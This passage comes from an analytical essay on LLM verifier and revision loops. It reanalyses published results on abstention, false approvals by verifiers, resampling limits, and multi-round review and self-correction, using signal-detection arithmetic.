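"Several rounds of verification" could describe either rule, but the two rules change the abstention rate in opposite directions, depending on whether a rejection leads to another try or ends the process. The iterative pipeline of Madhusudhan and colleagues follows the retry rule because it releases an answer if the verifier approves in any of its three rounds, although its reasoner also gets feedback.

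### When the same mistake recurs

The figures in the table are calculated as if each try, or each check, were independent. In practice, a verifier that approves a wrong answer once is likely to approve it again, and a reasoner that misreads a question may misread it the same way every time.

Suppose that 10% of wrong answers pass every check and the rest pass any given check with probability one in nine. A single check still has a false-approval rate of 20%, but three checks reduce it only to 10%, compared with 0.8% if the checks were independent. Retrying also has a weaker effect. If the verifier always approves the reasoner's answers on 10% of unanswerable questions and approves one in nine on the rest, the rate of correct abstention after three tries is 63%, compared with 51% if the tries were independent. If every repeat gives the same verdict, both rules give the same result as a single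 check.

The benefits of retrying also shrink when some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH collection on an average of 27% of tries. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

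Checks also repeat one another's mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. The judges approved about half of the wrong answers on average, and a third of the answers passed at least six judges. If the judges had erred independently at that average rate, only about 15% of the answers would have passed at least six.

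Taking a majority vote among judges doesn't necessarily fix this. Iyengar proves that a vote lowers the eventual share of approved answers that are right exactly when it multiplies the rate of false approvals by a larger factor than the rate of true ones. On the mathematics problems, going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised approval of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, though the overall success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change helped, cutting false approvals by a quarter and raising true ones by 7%.

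### Code that passes incomplete tests

Interest in retrying grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how often at least one of many samples was right. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, the share of real software issues for which at least one sample passed the project's tests rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Where no automatic test existed, it was hard to pick out the right sample. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of MATH problems with 100 samples, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best accuracy from choosing an answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

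Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a verifier sometimes approves wrong answers, resampling can't raise accuracy above the share of approved answers that are right. If that share for a weak model is lower than a strong model's accuracy on its first attempt, the weak model can't catch up, however many answers it samples.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to determine whether a program was correct. For example, one task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut off the decimals, and the original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. The researchers excluded tasks where a program failed the original tests but passed the larger suite,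 so the verifier rejected no correct programs in this experiment (t = 1).

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited samples, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. The formula predicts this pattern if f is the same for all models, because a lower p means wrong programs make up a larger share of the programs the verifier checks.

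Stroebl and colleagues also examined how many attempts are worth making. They gave a correct program a score of 1, no program a score of 0, and a wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They treated computation as free and allowed up to 200 attempts. The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and with high enough penalties it was zero. At low penalties, however, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

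The number of useful attempts has a limit only if tasks differ. If every task had the same p, t and f, each attempt would have the same expected score, pt − c(1 − p)f for a penalty of c, and the best number of attempts would be either zero or unlimited. Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones passed within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard ones, where wrong programs were more common.

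They also built a model with two kinds of task to explain the result. For Llama 3.1 8B, they treated 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier approved 25% of wrong programs. With these values, 84% of programs approved on the first attempt are correct, but the share falls to 72% with unlimited attempts.

An unanswerable question is the extreme case of a hard task, with p equal to zero. In the earlier example, with half the questions unanswerable, the best number of tries is two if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and three if it loses half as much. If it loses twice as much, it is better to answer nothing. If one question in ten is unanswerable and losses equal gains, five tries are worthwhile.

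### Stricter verifiers and stronger reasoners

The models in these experiments are now old, but the bound follows from the arithmetic and still holds for any fixed verifier. Later work mainly adds that t and f can change. If the verifier gives a score, raising the threshold for approval lowers both. Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy with a very large budget then depends on how t and f shrink together as the threshold rises. If some right answers score above every wrong one, accuracy can reach 100%. They also prove that results with few samples generally can't predict accuracy with a very large budget, because two verifiers can perform alike with few samples and differently with more.

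Retries are more useful with a strict verifier than with a lenient one. Suppose the verifier in the example approved only 2% of wrong answers. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, it would still approve about 53% of right ones. With three tries, the system would answer 67% of answerable questions correctly and abstain on 94% of unanswerable ones, compared with 54% and 80% for the lenient verifier with one try.

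With only one try, the strict verifier would let through right answers to 32% of answerable questions. Iyengar found a similar loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Checking a single attempt with a language-model verifier at a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a correct patch that the verifier rejected. The experiment's method for choosing thresholds used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

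Iyengar found that wrong programs pass HumanEval's original tests more often when the model is stronger, from 1.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured how often a passing program is wrong. Both findings can hold because a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

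Of these quantities, only the chance that a wrong answer passes matters for unanswerable questions. If language-model verifiers behave like the code tests, a better reasoner could make abstention worse, because its unsupported answers would be harder to reject. In a related result on mathematics problems, 16 of 19 reward models with a fixed threshold approved wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed. This adjustment isn't possible with a verifier that only approves or rejects.

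Retrying also weakens the protection of a low false-approval rate. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide attempts among problems, including some the model cannot solve. With a 5% false-approval rate and 16 attempts, the formula gives a 56% chance that an unsolvable problem ends with an approved wrong answer. Bae also tested real reward models on 414 GPQA questions that a small Llama model solved less than 30% of the time. Bae set the threshold to approve 5% of wrong answers and allowed an average of two attempts per question. Depending on the reward model, the system solved 0.8% or 1.0% of the questions and approved wrong answers to nearly 8%. With a perfect verifier, it would have solved 23%. The low solve rate reflects both the difficulty of the questions and the right answers that the reward models rejected.

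Adding more checks of the same kind may not help much. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open how tests written by models would perform. *Verification Trap* (2026) partly answers this question, using programming tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise. A system chose among 64 candidate programs using tests written by a model. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 did not change the rate of avoidable wrong choices on one benchmark and lowered it by 2.6 points on another.

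### Revising instead of redrawing

All the formulas above treat each try as a fresh draw, but in an iterative pipeline the reasoner receives the verifier's reasons for rejecting an answer. Bae places retries with feedback outside his model, and Stroebl and colleagues did not test them. If feedback raised the chance of a right answer from 60% on the first try to 80% on the second, 95% of the answers approved on the second try would be right, compared with 87% on the first. The bound for redrawing therefore does not apply to retries with feedback.

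On an unanswerable question, feedback can't produce a right answer, but an objection about missing evidence might lead the reasoner to abstain on its own. It might also lead the reasoner to defend the same unsupported answer more persuasively, which would raise f. Which effect is larger can't be calculated from the arithmetic, so finding out requires experiments that vary the number of rounds.

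## Three rounds against one on the MM-AQA questions

Madhusudhan and colleagues also ran every model and prompt in the iterative mode, where the verifier can send an answer back up to twice before it must decide. The questions, models and reasoner prompts are the same as in the single-check runs, so the difference in results is roughly the effect of the extra rounds. They conclude that one check matches or beats three rounds, and so the bottleneck is poor calibration rather than a lack of reasoning. Their published rates support the first conclusion better than the second.

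### What the verifier sends back

A verifier that requests a revision must state what is wrong, what correct reasoning should focus on, and which part of the evidence to use. The system adds this feedback to the reasoner's instructions, and the reasoner answers again, given the full question and evidence.

Such feedback suits a wrong answer to an answerable question, but for an unanswerable question there is no right part of the evidence to point to. The verifier has two conflicting instructions. The role description allows revision only when the evidence may support a different answer, so the verifier would send an unanswerable question back to the reasoner only if it misjudged the question. Under the printed prompt, the verifier sends an unanswerable question back in every round before the last.

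### The results for each model

The table covers all the runs with plain answers. Each pair shows the value with one check, then with up to three rounds. The false abstentions and d′ are calculated from the published rates by the same subtraction as before. The last column gives the change in d′ with its standard error.

| Plain answers | Answerable accuracy | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | d′ | Change in d′ |
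|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal prompt** | | | | | |
| Images, Sonnet 4.5 | 38% → 39% | 83% → 78% | 50% → 49% | 0.95 → 0.80 | −0.15 ± 0.16 |
| Images, GPT-5 | 54% → 59% | 62% → 46% | 22% → 12% | 1.07 → 1.07 | −0.01 ± 0.17 |
| Images, Qwen 2.5 | 36% → 34% | 56% → 70% | 29% → 37% | 0.72 → 0.86 | +0.13 ± 0.16 |
| Documents, Sonnet 4.5 | 46% → 46% | 85% → 83% | 42% → 42% | 1.24 → 1.15 | −0.09 ± 0.10 |
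| Documents, GPT-5 | 56% → 60% | 69% → 49% | 21% → 10% | 1.32 → 1.27 | −0.05 ± 0.10 |
| Documents, Qwen 2.5 | 45% → 50% | 64% → 59% | 32% → 23% or 35% | 0.85 → 0.97 or 0.62 | unclear |
| **Strong prompt** | | | | | |
| Images, Sonnet 4.5 | 36% → 38% | 90% → 89% | 50% → 50% | 1.28 → 1.22 | −0.06 ± 0.18 |
| Images, GPT-5 | 57% → 62% | 64% → 53% | 23% → 11% | 1.09 → 1.28 | +0.20 ± 0.17 |
| Images, Qwen 2.5 | 36% → 33% | 59% → 65% | 29% → 37% | 0.78 → 0.72 | −0.06 ± 0.16 |
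| Documents, Sonnet 4.5 | 45% → 45% | 94% → 95% | 45% → 43% | 1.70 → 1.84 | +0.14 ± 0.13 |
| Documents, GPT-5 | 57% → 59% | 75% → 63% | 21% → 13% | 1.47 → 1.46 | −0.01 ± 0.10 |
| Documents, Qwen 2.5 | 43% → 45% | 75% → 72% | 36% → 31% | 1.02 → 1.10 | +0.08 ± 0.10 |

Qwen's three-round row is unclear because the standard errors printed beside it in the source fit a run with about 400 answerable questions, not 837. The false-abstention rate is 23% if about half the answerable questions were missing, or 35% if the run was complete and the standard errors are wrong. The averages below exclude this row.

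GPT-5 changed the most. On images with the normal prompt, three rounds raised its answerable accuracy from 53.6% to 59.1% and nearly halved its false abstentions, but its correct abstentions fell from 61.7% to 45.8%. Its criterion c rose from 0.24 to 0.64, a clear shift towards answering, while d′ stayed the same. The same happened on documents, where c rose from 0.15 to 0.66. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* gives a similar account of how instructions affect refusals of unsafe requests.

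Sonnet's results were almost the same with three rounds as with one. With extra rounds, Qwen abstained more on images, for both answerable and unanswerable questions, and somewhat less on documents with the strong prompt.

### How firm the flat d′ is

No change in the table is larger than 1.2 times its standard error. The eleven clear changes average 0.01, with a standard error that would be about 0.04 if the rows were independent. The rows are not fully independent, because the models answered the same questions, but a general gain much above 0.1 looks unlikely.

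The biggest increase, for GPT-5 on images with the strong prompt, is weak evidence that feedback helps, because it depended on the style of reply. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step under the same prompt, three rounds lowered its d′ on the same questions from 1.28 to 1.05.

The standard errors come from the usual formula for a single pair of rates. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) illustrates it with a small experiment. With 14 trials of each kind, a d′ of 1.13 has a standard error of 0.50, and about the same d′ from an observer who says "yes" more readily has a standard error of 0.61. MM-AQA has more questions, so the standard error for one run is only about 0.12 on images and 0.08 on documents. Standard errors for the change between two runs are calculated as if the runs were separate samples. Because both runs used the same questions, the real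 error is probably somewhat smaller, but item-by-item results would be needed to tell by how much.

Schwarz recommends the odds ratio as a measure that doesn't assume normal distributions. Here it is the odds of abstaining on an unanswerable question divided by the odds of abstaining on an answerable one. With the normal prompt, GPT-5's odds ratio also barely moved, from 5.7 to 6.2 on images and from 8.7 to 8.9 on documents.

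Unequal spreads could still hide a loss. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* compared d′ with measures that allow for unequal spreads in 11 sets of human vision data. On average, d′ was about a third higher than those measures, and the excess was larger for people who were more reluctant to report a signal. GPT-5 became more reluctant to abstain with three rounds, so d′ may overstate the loop's performance. If the spread for answerable questions were 0.8 times that for unanswerable ones, the corrected measure on images would fall from 1.01 to 0.92.

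d′ can change by this much even when nothing should affect discrimination. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts came from an AI after being told in the prompt that 20% of them did or that 80% did. In all 14 comparisons where the models' answers were not already stuck at one extreme, the stated percentage reliably moved the criterion, and d′ changed by 0.10 on average. In the eleven clear rows from MM-AQA, the average absolute change in d′ is 0.09.

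### Less than three independent tries

If GPT-5's three tries had been independent, each with the same approval rate as the single check, the pipeline would have answered 76% of the unanswerable image questions instead of 54%. False abstentions would have dropped from 22% to 1% instead of to 12%, and d′ would have risen to about 1.6. On documents, the pipeline would have answered 67% of the unanswerable questions instead of 51%.

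Retrying therefore did less harm than the simple formula predicts, and also much less good. Some repetition is expected because Madhusudhan and colleagues ran the models at a low temperature (0.1), which tends to make a model produce nearly the same output each time. Feedback may have changed some answers while the reasoner repeated others, and it may also have led the reasoner to give up on some questions by itself. The final rates don't show how much each effect contributed.

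If we assume that the verifier's first-round verdicts matched those of the single check, we can estimate how well the later rounds separated answerable from unanswerable questions. On images, after the later rounds, the pipeline answered 45% of the answerable questions that the single check had refused and 26% of the unanswerable ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. On documents, it answered 53% and 30%, for a d′ of about 0.6. In both cases, the later rounds separated the two kinds of question about half as well as the first check.

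The later rounds also added mostly wrong answers. On images, GPT-5 gave about 70 more answers with three rounds than with one, and 24% of those extra answers were right, compared with 49% of the answers that passed the single check. On documents, it gave about 234 more, and 15% of those were right, compared with 53% for the single check.

Unanswerable questions account for most of this drop. Among the extra answers to answerable questions, 56% were right on images and 39% on documents, compared with about 70% for the single check on both sets. Questions that fail the first check are presumably harder, and feedback did not make up for that difficulty, though it may still have helped. The earlier calculation, in which feedback lifted the reasoner from 60% to 80% on its second try, was too optimistic for this pipeline.

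### Why Qwen went the other way

On images with the normal prompt, Qwen abstained on 52% of all questions with three rounds, up from 41% with one check. The difference is more than three times its standard error. An answer that passes the first round is final, so with an unchanged verifier, extra rounds can only turn abstentions into answers. The verifier must therefore have behaved differently in the iterative mode. It approved answers to 59% of the questions with one check, but at most 48% in the first of the three rounds.

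The two modes use the same checklist, but the prompt states which one the verifier is in. Qwen may object more freely when an objection only leads to another try, and then keep objecting until the rounds run out. This is a guess, but the mode probably affects Qwen's verdicts somehow, and perhaps those of the other two models too. Comparing one check with three rounds therefore also compares two slightly different verifiers.

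Models also differ in how they respond to pressure from another speaker. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) added a turn in which the user insisted on a claim. When the evidence was neutral, this raised abstention by 41 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and by 21 points for Qwen3.5, while Google's Gemma hardly changed. A confident statement in the assistant's own voice lowered abstention, by 32 points for Gemma and 7 for gpt-oss. The user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the pressure may not be the whole cause. Still, these results make it less surprising that the same feedback format made GPT-5 answer more and Qwen abstain more.

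### What the extra rounds cost

With the normal prompt, GPT-5 gave about 17 more right answers and about 53 more wrong answers to the 553 image questions in three rounds than in one. Of the additional wrong answers, 40 were to unanswerable questions and 13 were to answerable ones. If an abstention scores zero, the extra rounds raise the total score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.31 times the credit for a right one.

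This is the best case for three rounds among GPT-5's plain-answer runs. The break-even cost is 0.28 on images with the strong prompt, 0.18 on documents with the normal prompt and 0.13 on documents with the strong one. Someone who adds a verifier because wrong answers are harmful is unlikely to set the cost of a wrong answer that low.

Three rounds compare better with one when unanswerable questions are rare. If one question in ten were unanswerable and GPT-5's rates with the normal prompt stayed the same, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer would be about 0.9 on images and 0.5 on documents. A service whose users nearly always ask answerable questions could reasonably prefer three rounds, provided a wrong answer does only moderate harm.

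For Qwen on images, the same calculation favours three rounds for the opposite reason. With the normal prompt, three rounds removed about 7 right answers and 53 wrong ones, which improves the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.13 times the credit for a right one. The gain came from the verifier objecting more often, so a stricter single check might have achieved it with fewer calls.

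The sequential mode uses two model calls per question, and the iterative mode uses two to six. If GPT-5's first-round verdicts on images matched the single check's, about 40% of the questions went to a second round. If every abstention also came only after a third round, as the prompt prescribes, the iterative mode averaged between 3.4 and 3.6 calls per question, or roughly 50 additional calls for each additional right answer. For Sonnet, the same reasoning gives about 4.5 calls per question, more than twice as many as the sequential mode, with almost identical results.

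A lone model with the strong prompt needs only one call. On documents, GPT-5 alone with the strong prompt did slightly better than the loop with the normal prompt. It had higher accuracy on answerable questions (61% against 60%), more correct abstentions (54% against 49%) and fewer false abstentions (7% against 10%). On images, the loop abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than the lone model (46% against 37%), with similar false abstentions and slightly lower accuracy.

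### Whether calibration is the bottleneck

Madhusudhan and colleagues compare the modes by each system's best correlation score over the six prompt versions. One check scores higher than three rounds for both Sonnet (0.283 against 0.221 on images, 0.383 against 0.367 on documents) and GPT-5 (0.278 against 0.265 on images, 0.321 against 0.303 on documents). But the best scores may come from different prompts. Recomputed for matching prompts, GPT-5's image score is 0.19 in both modes with the normal prompt and plain answers. With the strong prompt, three rounds score higher for plain answers (0.26 against 0.23) and lower for step-by-step reasoning (0.20 against 0.28). The small gap in GPT-5's best scores therefore depends on which prompt versions happened to do well.

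They also write that more rounds amplify miscalibration when the reasoner is weakly calibrated, as they consider Qwen to be. But going from one check to three rounds slightly raised Qwen's best score, from −0.005 to −0.002 on images and from 0.171 to 0.200 on documents. Both pipelines scored below Qwen alone, so the drop came from adding the verifier, not from the extra rounds.

Whether the paper's wider conclusion holds depends on what calibration means. If poor calibration means that the system abstains too readily or not readily enough, a better threshold should fix the problem, but none does at GPT-5's d′ of 1.07. With the threshold set halfway between the two groups of questions, a system with that d′ would abstain on about 70% of the unanswerable questions and 30% of the answerable ones. To catch 90% of the unanswerable questions, it would have to abstain on 58% of the answerable ones.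 Catching 90% with only 10% false abstentions requires a d′ of about 2.6, and the highest value in the table is 1.84. If good calibration means instead that the system's uncertainty tracks whether the evidence is sufficient, the conclusion fits the results, but "discrimination" is a clearer name for what is missing.

The two problems need different remedies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* moved models' criterion towards acting, either by steering their internal activations or by training them to imitate their own steered behaviour. Neither method significantly changed sensitivity, the counterpart of d′. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready to act. Training on correct labels raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. Madhusudhan and colleagues recommend training models to abstain. The labels for that training would have to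 teach a model which questions lack an answer, not just to say "I don't know" more often.

It is harder to establish from these runs that depth of reasoning is not the bottleneck. The loop varies how many times the verifier reviews an answer, not how long either model reasons within a call. The nearest comparison is between plain and step-by-step answers with one check. Under the normal prompt, GPT-5's d′ on images was 1.12 with step-by-step reasoning and 1.07 without it. Under the strong prompt, the figures were 1.28 and 1.09. Both differences are within sampling error, but they don't rule out a benefit. Liu and colleagues found that the ability to abstain was largely unrelated to general skill at solving tasks across their 17 models, which gives the claim some independent support.

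The design also doesn't show whether the loop failed because of the verifier or the feedback. Each pipeline uses the same model as reasoner and verifier, so a question that misleads the reasoner may well mislead the verifier too. No run paired a weak reasoner with a stronger verifier, and no verifier was trained for the task. No run had the reasoner try again without seeing the objections, which would isolate the feedback's effect. Madhusudhan and colleagues logged the number of rounds and the feedback text for every pipeline run, but they report no results by round, so it isn't known whether the second or the third round did more harm.

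## Repeated review and revision: experiments that vary the number of rounds

A revision can repair a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round, k the share of right answers that stay right, and r the share of wrong answers that become right. Then

new accuracy = a·k + (1 − a)·r

Suppose a reasoner answers 60% of questions correctly, and a round of review and revision corrects 10% of its wrong answers, which adds 4 percentage points. Accuracy rises to 61% if the round also makes 5% of the right answers wrong, a loss of 3 points, but falls to 58% if it makes 10% of them wrong, a loss of 6 points.

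If k and r stay the same in every round, accuracy settles where losses equal repairs, so that a(1 − k) = (1 − a)r. Solving for a gives

long-run accuracy = r / (1 − k + r)

This level is 67% when k is 0.95 and 50% when k is 0.90. Accuracy moves towards it slowly. When k is 0.95, a reasoner that starts at 60% reaches 61% after one round, 61.9% after two and 62.6% after three. The level doesn't depend on where the reasoner starts, so the same review can help a weak reasoner and harm a strong one. With the same k, a reasoner that starts at 90% would drop to 86.5% after one round.

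A verifier protects k by accepting right answers. It also affects r, because flagging wrong answers makes repairs possible, but the reasoner still has to find a better answer. r tends to fall over successive rounds because the easy mistakes are fixed first.

### A second look for errors

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested only the review step of a round, in which a reviewer lists errors in a text, and left out revision. Song planted five errors in each of 10 programs, 10 technical documents and 10 presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 played every role.

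In the single review, the reviewer sees only the text, in a new session with no record of how its author produced it. The other three versions add a second review in another new session and combine the findings of both reviews. In one version, the second reviewer gets only the text. In another, it also gets follow-up questions from the first review. In the last, it gets the text, those questions and answers to them, which a separate "author" session writes from the text alone.

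| Average per text | Single review | Second review with questions | Second review with questions and answers | Fresh second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.96 | 3.03 | 3.10 |
| False alarms | 5.23 | 9.17 | 8.47 | 9.70 |
| Repeats of an error already found | 1.43 | 3.27 | 3.70 | 5.60 |
| F1 | 0.376 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.263 |

F1 combines the share of findings that were correct with the share of planted errors found. Song compared three two-review versions with the single review or with each other. F1 fell significantly in each comparison, except that adding the author's answers to the questions made no clear difference. In a pilot on ten texts, F1 fell again with a third round, from 0.270 to 0.216.

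Song reports four or five extra false alarms for each extra error found, but the published averages work out to between 8 and 12. With questions and answers, for example, the second review found 0.39 more errors and raised 3.24 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed error would be. Someone checking a safety procedure might accept eight false alarms to find one more real error.

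Song blames "false positive pressure", in which a reviewer that has already found the easy errors invents some when asked for more. That may happen when the reviewer knows about an earlier round, but it can't explain the worst result in the table, where a fresh second reviewer didn't know the text had been reviewed before. That reviewer added about 4.5 false alarms, slightly fewer than the 5.2 in an ordinary first review. A simpler explanation is that every review produces about five false alarms, which add up when reviews are pooled, while fewer findable errors remain after each review. If the two fresh reviews had caught errors independently, the second would have found about 1.2 of the errors the first missed, but it found 0.43.

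Song also describes "review target drift", in which the reviewer starts to criticise the conversation instead of the text. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings concerned the author's answers. Telling the reviewer to use the answers only for reference reduced false alarms from 11.4 to 10.5 per text. This drift matters for any pipeline in which the verifier reads the reasoner's defence along with its answer.

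The scoring makes the second review look somewhat worse than it was. Repeated findings lower precision, although a program could merge the duplicates. Without that penalty, the F1 gap between the single review and the question-and-answer version shrinks by more than a third. Real flaws that Song didn't plant also count as false alarms. Song recommends running separate reviews in parallel and keeping only findings that at least two of three reviewers report. This method had an F1 of 0.393, far better than two rounds but only a little better than one review.

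### When the model judges its own answer

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied the whole loop of checking and revising. Their system, Thought-ICS, has a model write a solution one step at a time and then judge its own answer. If the model thinks the answer is wrong, it names the first faulty step. The system discards that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the steps that remain. On one physics question, the model first blamed step 10, continued from step 9 and got the same wrong answer. It then traced the mistake back to step 6, and the next attempt succeeded.

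The experiments tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. When an oracle (a check against the known answer) decided which solutions to correct, accuracy rose by 20 to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Writing one step at a time raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average before any correction, which accounts for some of that gain.

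Without the oracle, Samanta and colleagues tried using a single verdict from the model and three ways of combining nine verdicts. The last column, derived from the published rates, gives the starting accuracy at which repairs and losses cancel out.

| When the system revises | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers spared | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
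| One verdict says wrong | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine say wrong | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Most of nine say wrong | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine say wrong | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

Changing the rule mostly moved the verifier's threshold. Its d′, a measure of how well it tells wrong answers from right ones, stays between 0.9 and 1.2 when calculated from the first two columns.

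Samanta and colleagues conclude that verification of any strictness breaks more answers than it fixes. They compare 10.9% with 6.2%, but the first is a share of the initially right answers and the second is a share of the initially wrong ones, so the number of answers broken or fixed also depends on initial accuracy. The models averaged about 52% before correction, which is above all four break-even points, so the conclusion holds for this mix of models and problems. At that starting point, using one verdict would lower accuracy by about 3 points, and revising whenever any verdict is negative would lower it by about 7. The conclusion needn't hold for a model that gets nearly everything wrong. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 4% of the problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, so it had few right answers that verification could break.

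Later rounds looked worse than early ones. On problems that took more attempts, the verifier flagged a larger share of the wrong answers but accepted a much smaller share of the right ones. Selection probably explains part of this. A problem reaches a third attempt only after repeated rejections, so any right answers still in the loop are likely to be ones the verifier tends to misjudge.

The loop was most harmful when it ended without an approval. Of the initially right answers still in the loop when the rounds ran out, 77% had turned wrong. When the verifier objected but the model could then find no faulty step, 51% of the initially right answers had turned wrong. Samanta and colleagues therefore added a safeguard that restores the first answer in both cases and keeps a revision only if the model approves it. With this safeguard, the system gained accuracy in nearly every round and beat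 two older self-correction methods on every model except the smallest.

### Revising an answer or writing a new one

A model's second answer may be better because the model reviewed its first answer or because it tried again. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, separated these two effects by running each second pass in two ways. In one, the model saw its first answer and could keep or change it. In the other, it answered again without seeing the first answer. They repeated each comparison ten times with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

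On a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, seeing the earlier answer made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 82.9% to 80.9%. Seeing the earlier answer also increased all five models' error when they guessed the star ratings of film reviews. The prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged needless changes. A more neutral prompt made the increase in rating error smaller but didn't eliminate it. Tao and colleagues report no significant improvement on any task, but their results include one for Claude, whose score rose from 53.0% to 54.8% on questions about the order of events.

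Human annotators did better under the same procedure, improving from 83% to 88% on the mathematics questions. GPT-5.2, which is newer than the five main models, dropped from 84.2% to 83.1%.

On the mathematics questions, the models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their mistakes. To see why accuracy still didn't rise, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct choice. The models then kept at least 97% of their right answers. Of their wrong answers, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B each corrected 17%, GPT-4o 33% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. Each question had four choices, so guessing among the other three would have corrected 33%.

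These are direct measurements of k, the share of right answers kept, and r, the share of wrong answers repaired. Mistral started at 75.0% accuracy, kept 97.8% of its right answers and repaired 17.1% of its wrong ones. The formula therefore gives 0.750 × 0.978 + 0.250 × 0.171 = 0.776, which is the accuracy that Tao and colleagues measured. If both rates held, repeated rounds would raise Mistral's accuracy to 89%.

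These rates probably do not stay constant from round to round. In a further test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised answers to the same questions up to five times, this time without an oracle. They worked from their own last answer, from two of their own answers, or from the other model's answer. Any gain came almost entirely in the first revision. The only clear gain came when a weaker model saw a stronger model's answer, and it also stopped after one revision. With constant rates, each round's gain would be k − r times the previous one, or 85% of it in the example at the start of this section. A gain that vanishes after one round suggests that the remaining wrong answers are much harder to repair.

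Tao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. A model that rereads its own answer receives no new information, so it can't become less uncertain about the truth. But the same reasoning would wrongly imply that thinking for longer never helps. A mathematics question already contains all the information needed to answer it, yet the model still has to work out the answer. The experiments are better evidence than the theory, though they cover short answers with little working to correct.

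### Feedback that is always correct

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) eliminated verifier mistakes by setting writing tasks that a program can check, such as producing a text of exactly 120 words that contains certain phrases. After each draft, the program lists every remaining violation. For a length task, it gives the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or cut, and any missing phrases. The model may revise up to eight times, and the loop stops at the first draft that passes.

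Correct drafts never go back for revision, so k is 1 and the success rate cannot fall. If r stayed above zero, every model's success rate would approach 100%. The table shows the cumulative success rate for some of the 19 models on two of the three kinds of task. Lexical tasks require particular words, often in particular positions.

| | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
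| Exact length, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Exact length, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Exact length, Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Lexical, GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.9% | 91.3% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Lexical, GLM-5.2 | 46.7% | 52.5% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| Lexical, Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 40.2% | 48.1% | 50.8% |

A correct error report was enough for the strongest models to fix their drafts, but not for most of the others. GLM-5.2's first revision fixed 11% of its failed lexical drafts. At that rate, its pass rate would have reached 79% after eight revisions, but it stopped at 59%, and the last two revisions fixed no drafts. On length tasks, by contrast, several models were still improving near the last revision.

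Llama 3.1 8B did far better on length than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters, so size doesn't explain which models can use the feedback. Differences in the first drafts don't explain it either. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen3 14B the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama brought 84.6% of them to the target and Qwen3 14B brought 15.8%.

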